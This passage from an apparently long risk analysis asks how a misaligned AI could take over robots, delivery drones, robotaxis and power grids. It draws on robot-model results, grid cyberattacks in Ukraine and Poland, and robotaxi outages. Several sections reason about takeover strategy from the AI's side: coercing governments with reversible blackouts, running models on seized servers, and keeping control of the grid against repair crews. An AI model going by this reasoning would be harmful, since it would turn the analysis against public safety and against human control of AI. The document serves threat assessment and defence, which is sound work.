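Many of the training examples come from teleoperators, people who steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the recorded movements, given the same images and prompt. Ai and colleagues also used robots' failed attempts and videos of people doing tasks. They labelled robot recordings with speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

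The labels let the company use recordings it might otherwise have thrown away. In a laundry-folding test, adding poorer recordings improved the models that had the labels but could make the models without them worse. Using these recordings eases the shortage of data on physical work, which Davidson and Hadshar gave as a reason for robots lagging behind office software.

### Three ways to teach a new task

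Binder writes that older factory arms could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. Robots running π0.7 did several short tasks from an instruction alone, including pressing the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a cooker. Ai and colleagues had not collected robot data for any of these tasks.

A single instruction did not work for longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, which can take five minutes and several stages. A person could instead coach the robot one spoken step at a time. Ai and colleagues used these coaching sessions to train a model that gives the instructions in the person's place. Across five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a human coach, and nobody had to record new movements.

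A capable AI could take over the coaching. Google DeepMind already divides the work similarly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a planning model that breaks a job into steps, looks up information when needed and passes the steps to whichever model moves the robot.

The third method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on recordings of the new job. When Physical Intelligence published the code and weights of an earlier model, π0, it expected most users to fine-tune it on small to medium amounts of their own data. In March 2026 the company reported a technique that speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours of training, according to Innovation Post's Italian report *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

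Skills can also move between robots. π0.7 learned to fold shirts from small, light arms, then folded them on a pair of much heavier industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. It changed its technique to grip the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. Ai and colleagues suggest that companies could record skills on cheap robots and transfer them to industrial ones. An AI that seized a factory could likewise bring in skills recorded elsewhere. But many factory arms have no cameras, and each would still need a suitable tool on its wrist.

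### Success rates

Most of the published results come from the laboratories that built the models. Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed many more instructions correctly than its developer's two previous models.

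Google DeepMind announced two new versions of its main robot-control model in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model in July that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor in November with better dexterity and reliability. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, the company tested the successor on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30 to 100% higher than before. For example, a task that had worked 40% of the time would work 52 to 80% of the time.

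The closest thing to an independent result comes from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), an academic paper that tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5, apparently in simulation. The model succeeded in 24% of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks. Its success rate on familiar tasks ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting an object onto a square peg.

| Model | Robot | Tasks | Success rate | Tester | Source |
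|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Arms with two-finger grippers | Familiar tasks | often over 90% | Developer | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7 | Arms with two-finger grippers | Tasks new to the model or to that robot | 60 to 80% | Developer | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid | Picking objects from a shelf, a table and the floor | 76%, 68% and 46% | Developer | Innovation Post |
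| Gemini Robotics 2 | Apollo humanoid with more dexterous hands | Unscrewing a light bulb, then screwing one in | 92% and 36% | Developer | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Two fixed arms | General pick and place, precise insertion | 74% and 90% | Developer | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Apollo 2 humanoids | Assembling car parts in factories | 96% | Developer | UA.News |
| π0.5 | Apparently a simulated arm | Unfamiliar tasks | 24% | Academics | *Embodied Interpretability* |

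These rates are not directly comparable. π0.5 is a year older than π0.7 and the tasks differ, so the gap between 24% and 60 to 80% could come from real progress, easier tasks or both. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is new, because their data covers so many situations that a similar skill may appear under another name.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate these models, raises the more basic problem that success rates don't show why a robot succeeded. The robot might have worked out how to handle an unfamiliar object, or the object might resemble one in its training data. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the meaning of the instruction and the physics of the task separately. The difference could matter for a seized machine, since repairing damaged equipment is likely to involve shapes and forces that aren't in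 any recording.

Chinese groups are working on the same kind of model. *PhysBrain 1.5* (DeepCybo Team, 2026) reports an average score of 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It gives only selected examples of movement, which are much weaker evidence than a success rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a paper on the safety of robot models, cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement data, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year more than 50 years to record.

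An AI without human helpers would also need its robots to detect their own failures. Innovation Post reports that when Google DeepMind's planning model had to place a task's progress in one of five bands, it chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It scored 91% at recognising when to stop an action. If a robot had a 70% chance of success at each step and never retried, it would finish a five-step job only 17% of the time. Retrying would help a lot if the robot detected the failure and had not broken anything.

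### Robots at work in 2026

Google DeepMind's factory test used Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the US company Apptronik. UA.News reports that these robots assembled components at several Mercedes-Benz plants in Europe with a 96% success rate, but does not give their speed or the amount of human supervision. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult.

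If a robot failed once in every 25 attempts, an ordinary factory could station a worker beside the line to correct the errors. In a factory without people, this failure rate would be a serious problem. If 20 assembly steps each worked 96% of the time, only about 44% of products would come through without an error.

Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. If an AI moved robots quickly between jobs, they would probably make more mistakes, at least with models like today's.

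The best results over long periods come from simpler robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, which uses its models in robots for warehouse workstations. Ultra reported that one robot packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure measures time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's chart shows an output of 125 to 175 items an hour for its robots, or roughly one every 20 to 30 seconds. It gives no figure for people doing the same work.

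Weave, a home-robot company, uses the models to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's initial training, remote staff had to step in half as many times. Both companies fine-tuned the models for their jobs, so their results are better evidence of how well a robot can master one task than of how quickly it can change tasks.

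These robots all still rely on remote staff for difficult cases, which would be a problem for an AI without human helpers. One person might cover about 27 of Ultra's robots if no two needed help at once. An AI could replace those staff if it could steer the robots as well as they do, but it would have to succeed in the situations where the current model fails.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks control is a bigger obstacle than hardware, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Binder goes further and writes that hardware is not the bottleneck. He points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories could change the work to suit the machines, for example by mounting a tool directly on an arm so the robot doesn't need a hand to grip it.

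A prosthetic hook shows how much a simple device can do under skilled control. But its wearer can feel some resistance through the cable and harness, and has usually handled objects since childhood. A robot has neither advantage unless engineers supply sensors and training data.

Lee emphasises the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He says that dancing is fairly easy for robots, whereas picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force. According to Collier, the moderator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals people rely on when they handle things, so a model has no suitable data to learn from.

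Collier also gave a common reply to Brooks, which is that a driverless car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but its lidar and radar make up for it. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Lee still thinks that steel and plastic might never match some abilities of living hands, such as healing after a cut. He compares robot hands to aircraft, which outperform birds in many respects but can't land on a branch.

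Having a person steer the same robot can separate the two explanations. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the robot's body was good enough for the task. Ultra's remote staff often provide this evidence when they step in after the model fails and complete the order with the same robot.

In a more careful comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten very experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with the heavy industrial arms, which none of them had used for that job before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. (The paper reports 30 human attempts, which cannot produce exactly 80.6%, so one of its figures is slightly off.) The model therefore did about as well as skilled people on their first tries. The operators would probably have improved with practice, so the arms may be capable of more than either result shows.

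All the arms in those experiments had plain two-finger grippers, and π0.7 also used them to make espresso, peel vegetables and build cardboard boxes. This supports Binder's view for a wide range of household and packing work. The light bulb results are harder to interpret. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up a thread that the hand partly hides from the cameras, so a sense of touch would help, but better control might too. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also judged that dexterity still lagged behind the model's whole-body control.

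If control is the main limit, a misaligned AI could make seized robots far more useful soon after taking them by installing a better model. If hands are the main limit, the AI would first have to make new hands and fit them to each robot. Cotra acknowledges that she needs to learn more about the physical limits. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time, and asks whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand.

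Current evidence suggests that control is the main limit on robots' ability to move objects, pack them and do simple assembly. Their hands may be a bigger limit in work with threads, cables and small fasteners. Repairing electrical equipment involves a lot of that work, so the tasks that keep the AI's data centres running could be among the last that robots become able to do.

### Where the robot's computer is

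π0.7 runs on an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centres. Generating the pictures that guide its movements takes four more. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, so together they could use 3.5 kilowatts, which would quickly drain a humanoid's battery. Companies therefore often run the model elsewhere and send the robot its movements over a network. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models the same way.

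A robot that depends on a distant model stops being useful when someone cuts its link. Each plan from π0.7 covers about a second of movement on most of the company's robots, so a robot that lost its connection would run out of instructions almost immediately. A slow connection could also be a problem, because Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, and longer delays could disrupt it. An AI would have to keep control of the servers, the network and the robots, and owners could stop it by cutting off any one of them.

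Running the model on the robot itself removes that weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller model that runs on local devices, though only selected testers can use it. A robot with such a model could keep working after its owner cut the connection, until it needed charging or failed at something. If it lost access to the larger planning model, it could continue a familiar job but would struggle with a new one. A factory could also run its robots from a powerful computer beside the line, and the owner would then have to cut the building's power or go inside to stop them.

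Vermeer and colleagues think robots without such onboard computing are probably less useful to an attacker. This is true in a long struggle for control, but less so at the start, because an intruder who controls one company's servers can direct all the robots that take their movements from them at once. A misaligned AI that was already the model running on those servers would not need to break in.

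### Whether generality creates the hazard

Foundation models strengthen part of RAND's argument that general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones. A skill one robot learns can spread to every robot with the same model and a similar body, so an AI could give thousands of machines a new task with one update.

They also weaken RAND's case for preferring specialised robots, since a robot may be specialised only because of its software. A pair of robot arms that packs boxes has much the same hardware as a pair that folds laundry. RAND's proposal to leave out hands, strength and speed that a job doesn't need would be less affected, because a software update can't add them.

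Developers are trying to make general-purpose models refuse dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind published 1,500 prompts that test whether a person can persuade a robot to do something harmful. UA.News reports that a system using the company's Gemini 4 Argon model acted safely in 98.8% of cases, whereas Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 73.5% on Google's benchmark. Such refusals protect against people who give robots harmful instructions, but they would do little against an AI that could replace the model or send commands straight to the motors.

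The ability to take on new tasks is also less useful when a robot is unreliable, and how much this matters depends on what the hijacker wants. A robot that failed at three new tasks in ten could still serve a saboteur, since one success might be enough, but it would be too unreliable for an AI that needed working transformers, because a single bad connection can ruin one. General-purpose robots could therefore become dangerous well before they could keep an AI's hardware running. A hijacked truck could also do some of the damage without any ability beyond driving.

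## How much harm commandeered vehicles, drones and power grids could do

A misaligned AI could do harm with vehicles, drones or power grids without retooling factories or retraining robots. It could use that harm to coerce people, for example to make a government leave the AI's data centres alone or to keep technicians at work. Its success would depend on how much damage the machines could do and how long it could credibly threaten more.

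### Civilian machines compared with weapons

Delivery drones are small because people mostly order small things. They generally carry less than 10 pounds per delivery, according to Scientific American, while a truck can carry thousands of pounds on one run. Zipline, a US drone company, lists two aircraft. One carries 4 pounds on round trips of more than 120 miles, and the other carries 8 pounds to homes within 10 miles. Some drones are bigger, such as the Orca, which can lift about 33 pounds, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *100-km range, 15-kg payload* (2026).

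Suppose an AI seized 10,000 drones of the size that Zipline uses for home delivery. The number is an assumption. If all of them flew fully loaded at once, they would lift:

10,000 × 8 pounds = 80,000 pounds, or about 36 tonnes

A standard 155-millimetre artillery shell weighs about 100 pounds, so the whole fleet could carry the weight of 800 shells. A modest military stock of 10,000 shells, also an assumption, weighs over 12 times what the fleet could carry. A fleet of 10,000 Orcas could carry the weight of about 3,300 shells, or a third of the stock. Ukraine's artillery has at times fired several thousand shells in a day.

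Weight is a crude measure, since much of a shell is steel casing and a drone can fly more than once. But the comparison also overstates the danger from drones, because shells are already weapons and delivery drones carry coffee and medicine. To use the drones as weapons, the AI would still have to get munitions from the people who guard them.

Weapons also have a longer reach than civilian machines. A Tomahawk cruise missile carries a warhead of about 1,000 pounds for roughly 1,000 miles, so it can hit a capital from another country. A home-delivery drone can reach only the area around its base, and robotaxis can travel further but only by road.

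Robotaxis and other civilian machines have almost no physical protection. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A hijacker might change the software to make a car ignore the cone, but the car would still have ordinary tyres and no armour.

Civilian machines are especially bad at holding ground, which an AI would need to do to control territory. Soldiers hold a bridge by staying there, watching who comes, and deciding who may cross. A car can obstruct the bridge until somebody tows it away, and a small drone can stay in the air for perhaps an hour. Neither can search a building or guard prisoners. Today's humanoid robots can't do these things either, though more capable ones might one day do some of them.

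Both armies in Ukraine first used commercial drones mainly as scouts. The drones became important weapons once each side could supply munitions, trained operators and replacements in huge quantities. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, the fleet in the calculation above would last a month. An AI that had seized it could replace the operators, but it would have no factory supplying more munitions or aircraft.

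Even Russia has struggled to keep up its strikes on Ukraine's power system. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024), a report for the US Congress, concludes that a shortage of missiles able to get past Ukrainian air defences limited them. A hijacker with no arms industry would run short much sooner.

### Why surprise matters and why it fades

Armies usually have to gather before they attack, and foreign governments watch for this. Civilian machines, however, are already in place, and people are used to seeing them. An AI that controlled their central systems could act in many cities at once, while police and repair crews mostly plan for emergencies in one area at a time. RAND's worst case, in which robots destroy infrastructure and slow troops across a country, relies heavily on such simultaneous action.

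The AI could use this surprise only once. After the first misuse, owners everywhere would start checking their machines, and governments could ground whole classes of them. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and more than 4,000 did so in under three hours. That worked because human pilots obeyed. To stop hijacked machines, owners would have to cut their connections or power. A grounding order would still take out of service any machines that the AI had not yet seized.

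An attacker whose armed forces are ready to act can gain a lot from a short disruption. Humphreys notes that Russia disabled the Viasat satellite network in Ukraine an hour before its 2022 invasion, in one of the few known effective cyberattacks on Ukrainian critical infrastructure during the war. US officials told The New York Times that hackers cut the power in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, most residents got power back within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the raid waited up to 36 hours.

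Hacking's role in the Caracas blackout is disputed, since Venezuela's energy minister shared a video of physical damage and some experts suspected bombs designed to short-circuit power lines. Either way, a few minutes of darkness helped because soldiers were already on their way. An AI that had only robotaxis and delivery drones would have no comparable force to send.

### Disruption without destruction

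An AI could cause a lot of trouble just by stopping machines, without damaging anything. Cars that stopped in the road would hold up ambulances and buses, as robotaxis stranded by outages already have on a small scale. If warehouse robots stopped, the goods would take much longer to reach. Zipline claims that its drone deliveries help doctors save more than 10,000 lives a year. If that is right, grounding the drones could lead to deaths.

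The severity of the disruption would depend on how quickly people could take over the work. A supplier that still employs drivers might miss a day's deliveries, while one that had sold its ordinary vans and dismissed its drivers could take weeks to recover. The harm from stopping civilian machines will therefore grow as companies automate, even if the machines become no more dangerous.

Fear can spread much further than the disruption that causes it. Officials found no evidence of malice in the US outages of November 2026, and President Trump blamed a halt to flights on very old equipment. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) says the outages still fuelled public fears of a much larger attack.

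Attacks on water systems that summer also drew attention out of proportion to their size. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* reports that hackers, who US officials suspected were in Iran, hit dozens of US wastewater plants across 12 states. Some places had flooding or low water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. The attacks worried the White House.

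An AI could therefore frighten people with little effort, but fear alone wouldn't make them obey. To coerce a government, the AI would have to make clear who was responsible and what would make the attacks stop. A government that blamed the attacks on old equipment would send engineers and make no concessions. But if the AI revealed itself, it could no longer pass off its attacks as equipment failures, and owners would start taking their machines back.

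Hijacking machines could also hurt the AI by reducing public trust in them. If one company's robotaxis were hijacked, passengers would probably avoid all robotaxis, and regulators might suspend them. Companies would then buy fewer of the machines that the AI hoped to control later. An AI that wanted only to damage the economy might accept this, but one waiting for larger fleets would have a strong reason not to misuse existing ones.

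Disruption can also make other harm worse. On 2 December 2026, while Kyiv had power cuts after a Russian strike, a cyberattack took down the website that residents use to check when their electricity will be off, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv electricity operator's website hacked amid widespread power outage*. The cyberattack didn't cut anyone's power, but it made the blackout harder to live with. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025), a study of Ukraine's wartime electricity supply, recommends one central source of public information about outages, partly to limit panic.

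### Attacks on power grids

An attacker could do far more harm through a power grid than through a fleet of cars, because almost everything else needs electricity. On 23 December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The hackers also erased files on the companies' computers and blocked their phone lines, apparently to slow the repairs.

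The power still came back within three to six hours. Staff travelled to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode, and closed the circuit breakers by hand, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. At one of the companies, which supplies the Kyiv region, 80,000 customers lost power at about half past three in the afternoon, and all were reconnected before seven. The control systems took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still working under constraints two months later.

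The next attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out northern Kyiv and nearby areas around midnight. Engineers again switched to manual mode. They began restoring power after about 30 minutes and finished after an hour and a quarter (The Hacker News, 2016). The head of the national grid company said that the loss was 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption (IBTimes UK, *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*). *Industroyer*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, gives similar figures. Humphreys writes that there were "no major outages" in 2016, presumably because this one was so short.

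Hackers attacked Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. They hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyber incident team. Operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a turbine at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff responded quickly enough to keep the heat on.

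Hackers took a British power station offline for four days in 2026, but it was small enough that the national grid could absorb the loss. A government source quoted by Ynetnews called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

In Ukraine, hackers caused blackouts mostly by sending false commands to working equipment. A circuit breaker that opens on a false command is usually undamaged, and a worker who can reach it can close it again. Restoring power this way requires enough people who know the equipment, a way for them to communicate, and breakers that still work without the control system. It is also risky. In 2016, Ukrainian crews had to reconnect lines without a full view of the network, which could have damaged equipment.

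SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. A misaligned AI's advantage would therefore grow if utilities replaced field crews with remote controls and robots, because the same attack could last much longer and the AI might control the robots as well.

Humphreys lists Russian errors and some luck among the reasons the attacks on Ukraine did so little, along with the operators' experience and foreign help. Despite long preparation, the Russian hackers apparently struggled to understand how the software they had entered related to the machinery it controlled. An AI that understood both the software and the machinery well might make fewer mistakes.

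### When the equipment is destroyed

Physical attacks have caused far longer blackouts than hacking. In Berlin, an arson attack on 3 January 2026 left 45,000 households without power for five days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*, or about 5.4 million household-hours. The 2015 hack in Ukraine cut off five times as many customers, but for at most six hours, or about 1.35 million customer-hours. By this measure, a local group of arsonists cut off about four times as much supply as the hackers did. E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's threat-sharing centre, judged the Ukrainian outages small at the national scale, though serious for the companies involved.

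Russia's bombing of Ukraine's power grid was on a much larger scale. Humphreys reports that missiles and drones damaged or destroyed 41 of 94 crucial high-voltage substations in government-held territory. Between the invasion in February 2022 and the end of that year, available generating capacity fell from 37.6 to 13.6 gigawatts, partly because Russia had captured some of the power stations. The average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks between 10 October and the end of December.

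Workers have to find, move and install a replacement for a wrecked transformer, rather than just close a switch. Large transformers are made to order and hard to find. US utilities reported in late 2022 that even the smaller ones used for local distribution took more than a year to arrive. Jermalavičius and colleagues note that power stations are harder, slower and more expensive to restore than the rest of the grid. Ukraine had lost over half its pre-invasion generating capacity by early summer 2024.

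Ukraine nevertheless avoided a complete collapse. It had stockpiled spare equipment and inherited more capacity from the Soviet Union than it needed. Its grid company said crews cut the time to install a large transformer from two or three months to three or four days. Other countries donated equipment and sold Ukraine electricity. An AI that attacked many countries at once could reduce this foreign help, since each government would want to keep its own spare transformers.

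A software attack on the US power grid that caused $100 billion of lasting economic damage would be very hard to carry out. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research institute GovAI, estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. Comparing such an outage with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid gives a similar ratio, since 100 million people losing power for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours and the 2015 attack caused 1.35 million customer-hours of outages.

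GovAI found no single technical obstacle that makes such an attack impossible. The main limit is the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This severely limits human attackers, but it might limit an AI less, because the hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes could work on many targets at once. GovAI studied people who use AI, and it expects fear of retaliation to restrain the most capable states. A misaligned AI already at war with humanity would have less to fear from retaliation, though it could still lose its data centres.

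GovAI considers attacks that do $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier. Such attacks could kill people, particularly in winter, but a country would probably survive them and become much more careful about its grid.

The bombing also didn't force Ukraine to negotiate, and the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank cited by Humphreys, judged in April 2023 that Russia's campaign against the grid had failed for that reason. Russia was demanding a great deal, and Ukrainians had reason to fear what would follow if they gave in. A government might yield more easily to a smaller demand, such as leaving one company's servers running, especially if it didn't yet understand what the AI intended.

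### The grid dilemma

The AI would need the grid too. Its data centres would use huge amounts of electricity, and most have diesel generators with fuel for only a day or a few days. If it blacked out the region around its own servers, it would soon depend on fuel deliveries from the people it was attacking. Destroying transformers would be worse for the AI, because it would have to wait for replacements.

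Damage to the grid would also limit production at any factories the AI had seized. Humphreys reports that major industrial companies in Ukraine had to cut production because they lacked electricity, even though their production lines were intact. An AI that wrecked the grid to weaken its opponents would also stop its own supply of spare parts.

A misaligned AI that controlled a power grid could try to cut off some districts and spare others. Grid operators do this when supplies run short, so it is possible in principle. But a sudden large change in one part of a grid can disrupt the rest. On 28 April 2025, a failure that began in Spain blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds, and operators needed until the next morning to restore the power. An AI with better models of the network might avoid such accidents, but its opponents could still see which places it wanted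 to keep running.

Those opponents could also use the manual controls that ended the blackouts in Ukraine. Crews can open a breaker by hand to disconnect a data centre, just as they can close one to reconnect a town. The AI could stop them only if it could keep them away by force or had persuaded them that the data centre was harmless.

An AI could coerce people more effectively with a blackout it could reverse, because they would have a reason to comply if doing so would bring the power back. If it destroyed the transformers, it couldn't offer to restore power. It would therefore want to keep control of a working grid, as the hackers in Caracas reportedly did for a few minutes. But it would have to do so for weeks while engineers tried to disconnect the control room and run the substations by hand.

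The dilemma would be weaker for an AI with its own power supply. Some data centres already run gas turbines on site, although those still need gas from a pipeline run by others. The dilemma would also be weaker for an AI with copies in several countries, which could black out one country while running on servers in another. The country it attacked would have to rely on a foreign government to switch those servers off, and that government might hesitate if the AI was helping it or threatening its grid too.

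## How long the machines would run without maintenance

A misaligned AI that kept the power on and held off the owners would still have to keep its seized machines working. They need charging, cleaning, fresh supplies and repairs, and people do most of that work today. Some needs come up every hour and others every few years. A machine stops at the first need that nobody meets, so the AI might get only a day's use out of a machine built to last ten years.

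### What a robotaxi needs

According to Waymo, its 3,000 cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 190 miles per car per day. Most were electric Jaguars, which had an official US range of about 230 miles when new. The average car therefore used most of a full charge every day, and depot staff had to plug it in.

Cars also ask remote staff for advice, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often, according to his office. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, so if each helps one car at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4% of the time. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule,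 according to a commentary reposted by Human Progress (2026).

Several companies told Markey that a car that can't reach its remote staff will often pull over and wait, so cars would stop throughout the day if a fleet lost those staff. But an AI could take over the remote staff's job more easily than any other, because it consists of looking at camera images and sending a short reply.

The depot work is much harder to replace. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo has over 3,800 cars in 14 cities and about 70 workers at each depot. Even with only one depot per city, Waymo would have nearly 1,000 depot workers, or one for every four cars. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) describes four teams at its Arizona centre: technicians, dispatchers, staff who respond to cars in difficulty, and staff who help riders. An AI could do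 much of the work of the last three from a server, but the technicians' work is physical.

Electrek reports that a contractor, Element, will handle much of Waymo's charging infrastructure and maintenance coordination, so an AI in control of Waymo's servers would still need Element to keep doing that work. After a collision, a US-based Waymo team deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

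An AI using driverless cars to move cargo could leave the seats dirty but would need clean sensors. Waymo's cars have devices that clean their sensors, though a technician still has to fix a cracked cover or a knocked camera and then recalibrate the sensor. The cars also need software fixes. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). An AI might be good at writing such fixes, but it would have to notice a fault before the cars were damaged.

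Parts wear out more slowly. If a set of tyres lasts 30,000 miles, a car driving 190 miles a day needs new ones after about five months.

### The outages in San Francisco and Wuhan

San Francisco's blackout on 20 December 2025 showed what happens when robotaxis lose some of this support. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some stalled while waiting for replies from remote staff. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which made it harder for the cars to reach anyone for help while the traffic lights were out.

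The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, about 4% of the day's stoppages. Waymo told the other cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The few cars that remained stopped did most of the harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so crews might have to free them in a particular order. An AI that left stuck cars in the road could therefore lose the use of working cars behind them.

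Baidu's robotaxi fleet in Wuhan stayed off the road for much longer after a stoppage on 31 March 2026. About 100 cars stalled, perhaps a tenth of the fleet, since the company had more than 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, according to a summary in Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

A voice message in one car cited a "network issue", according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and a professor at Tongji University also thought a communication failure was the more likely cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their safety rules required. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by late July.

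If the commentary is right, self-driving cars can still depend on a distant server to keep moving. China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require a car to cope on its own when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. That would be safer for passengers, but a hijacked car that met the standard could keep going after its owner cut the connection.

China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April, which prevented companies from adding cars. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Officials resumed issuing licences in some cities after finishing a safety review in late June, according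 to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources.

ifeng (2026) reported that Baidu's service had returned to three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after it stopped. Most of the cars had spent the first three of those months under covers in remote car parks. Their return suggests that machines survive long storage fairly well, although Baidu's technicians could prepare them first.

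### Factory arms and lights-out plants

Factory arms need much less attention than cars. In its manuals, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc typically tells owners to replace the batteries that preserve an arm's position data every year or year and a half, and to change its gear grease every three years or 11,520 working hours. An arm running day and night would reach that total in 16 months. Skipping a grease change wouldn't stop the arm at once, but its gears would wear faster.

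Manufacturers often advertise an average of around 100,000 hours between failures, which is more than 11 years. This is an average across many robots, so it does not mean that each one will run for 11 years. A production line also stops much more often than its individual arms do. If failures strike at random and every arm is essential, the average time between stoppages is the average for one arm divided by the number of arms. For a line with 200 arms:

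100,000 ÷ 200 = 500 hours, or about three weeks

Other problems usually stop a factory line before its robot arms fail. Spot-welding tips wear down after a few hundred welds. Machines can reshape them automatically, but somebody has to keep supplying new ones. Parts also jam or arrive late, and a person may need to reset an interlock.

A few lights-out factories run without people for long periods. CNN Money reported in 2003 that Fanuc's robots in Japan were building about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for as long as 30 days. People still had to supply materials, take away finished robots and repair the equipment between runs. Smaller machine shops often run unattended overnight, after the day shift loads metal blanks and fresh cutting tools. A machine with 60 blanks that each take 20 minutes can run for 20 hours before it runs out.

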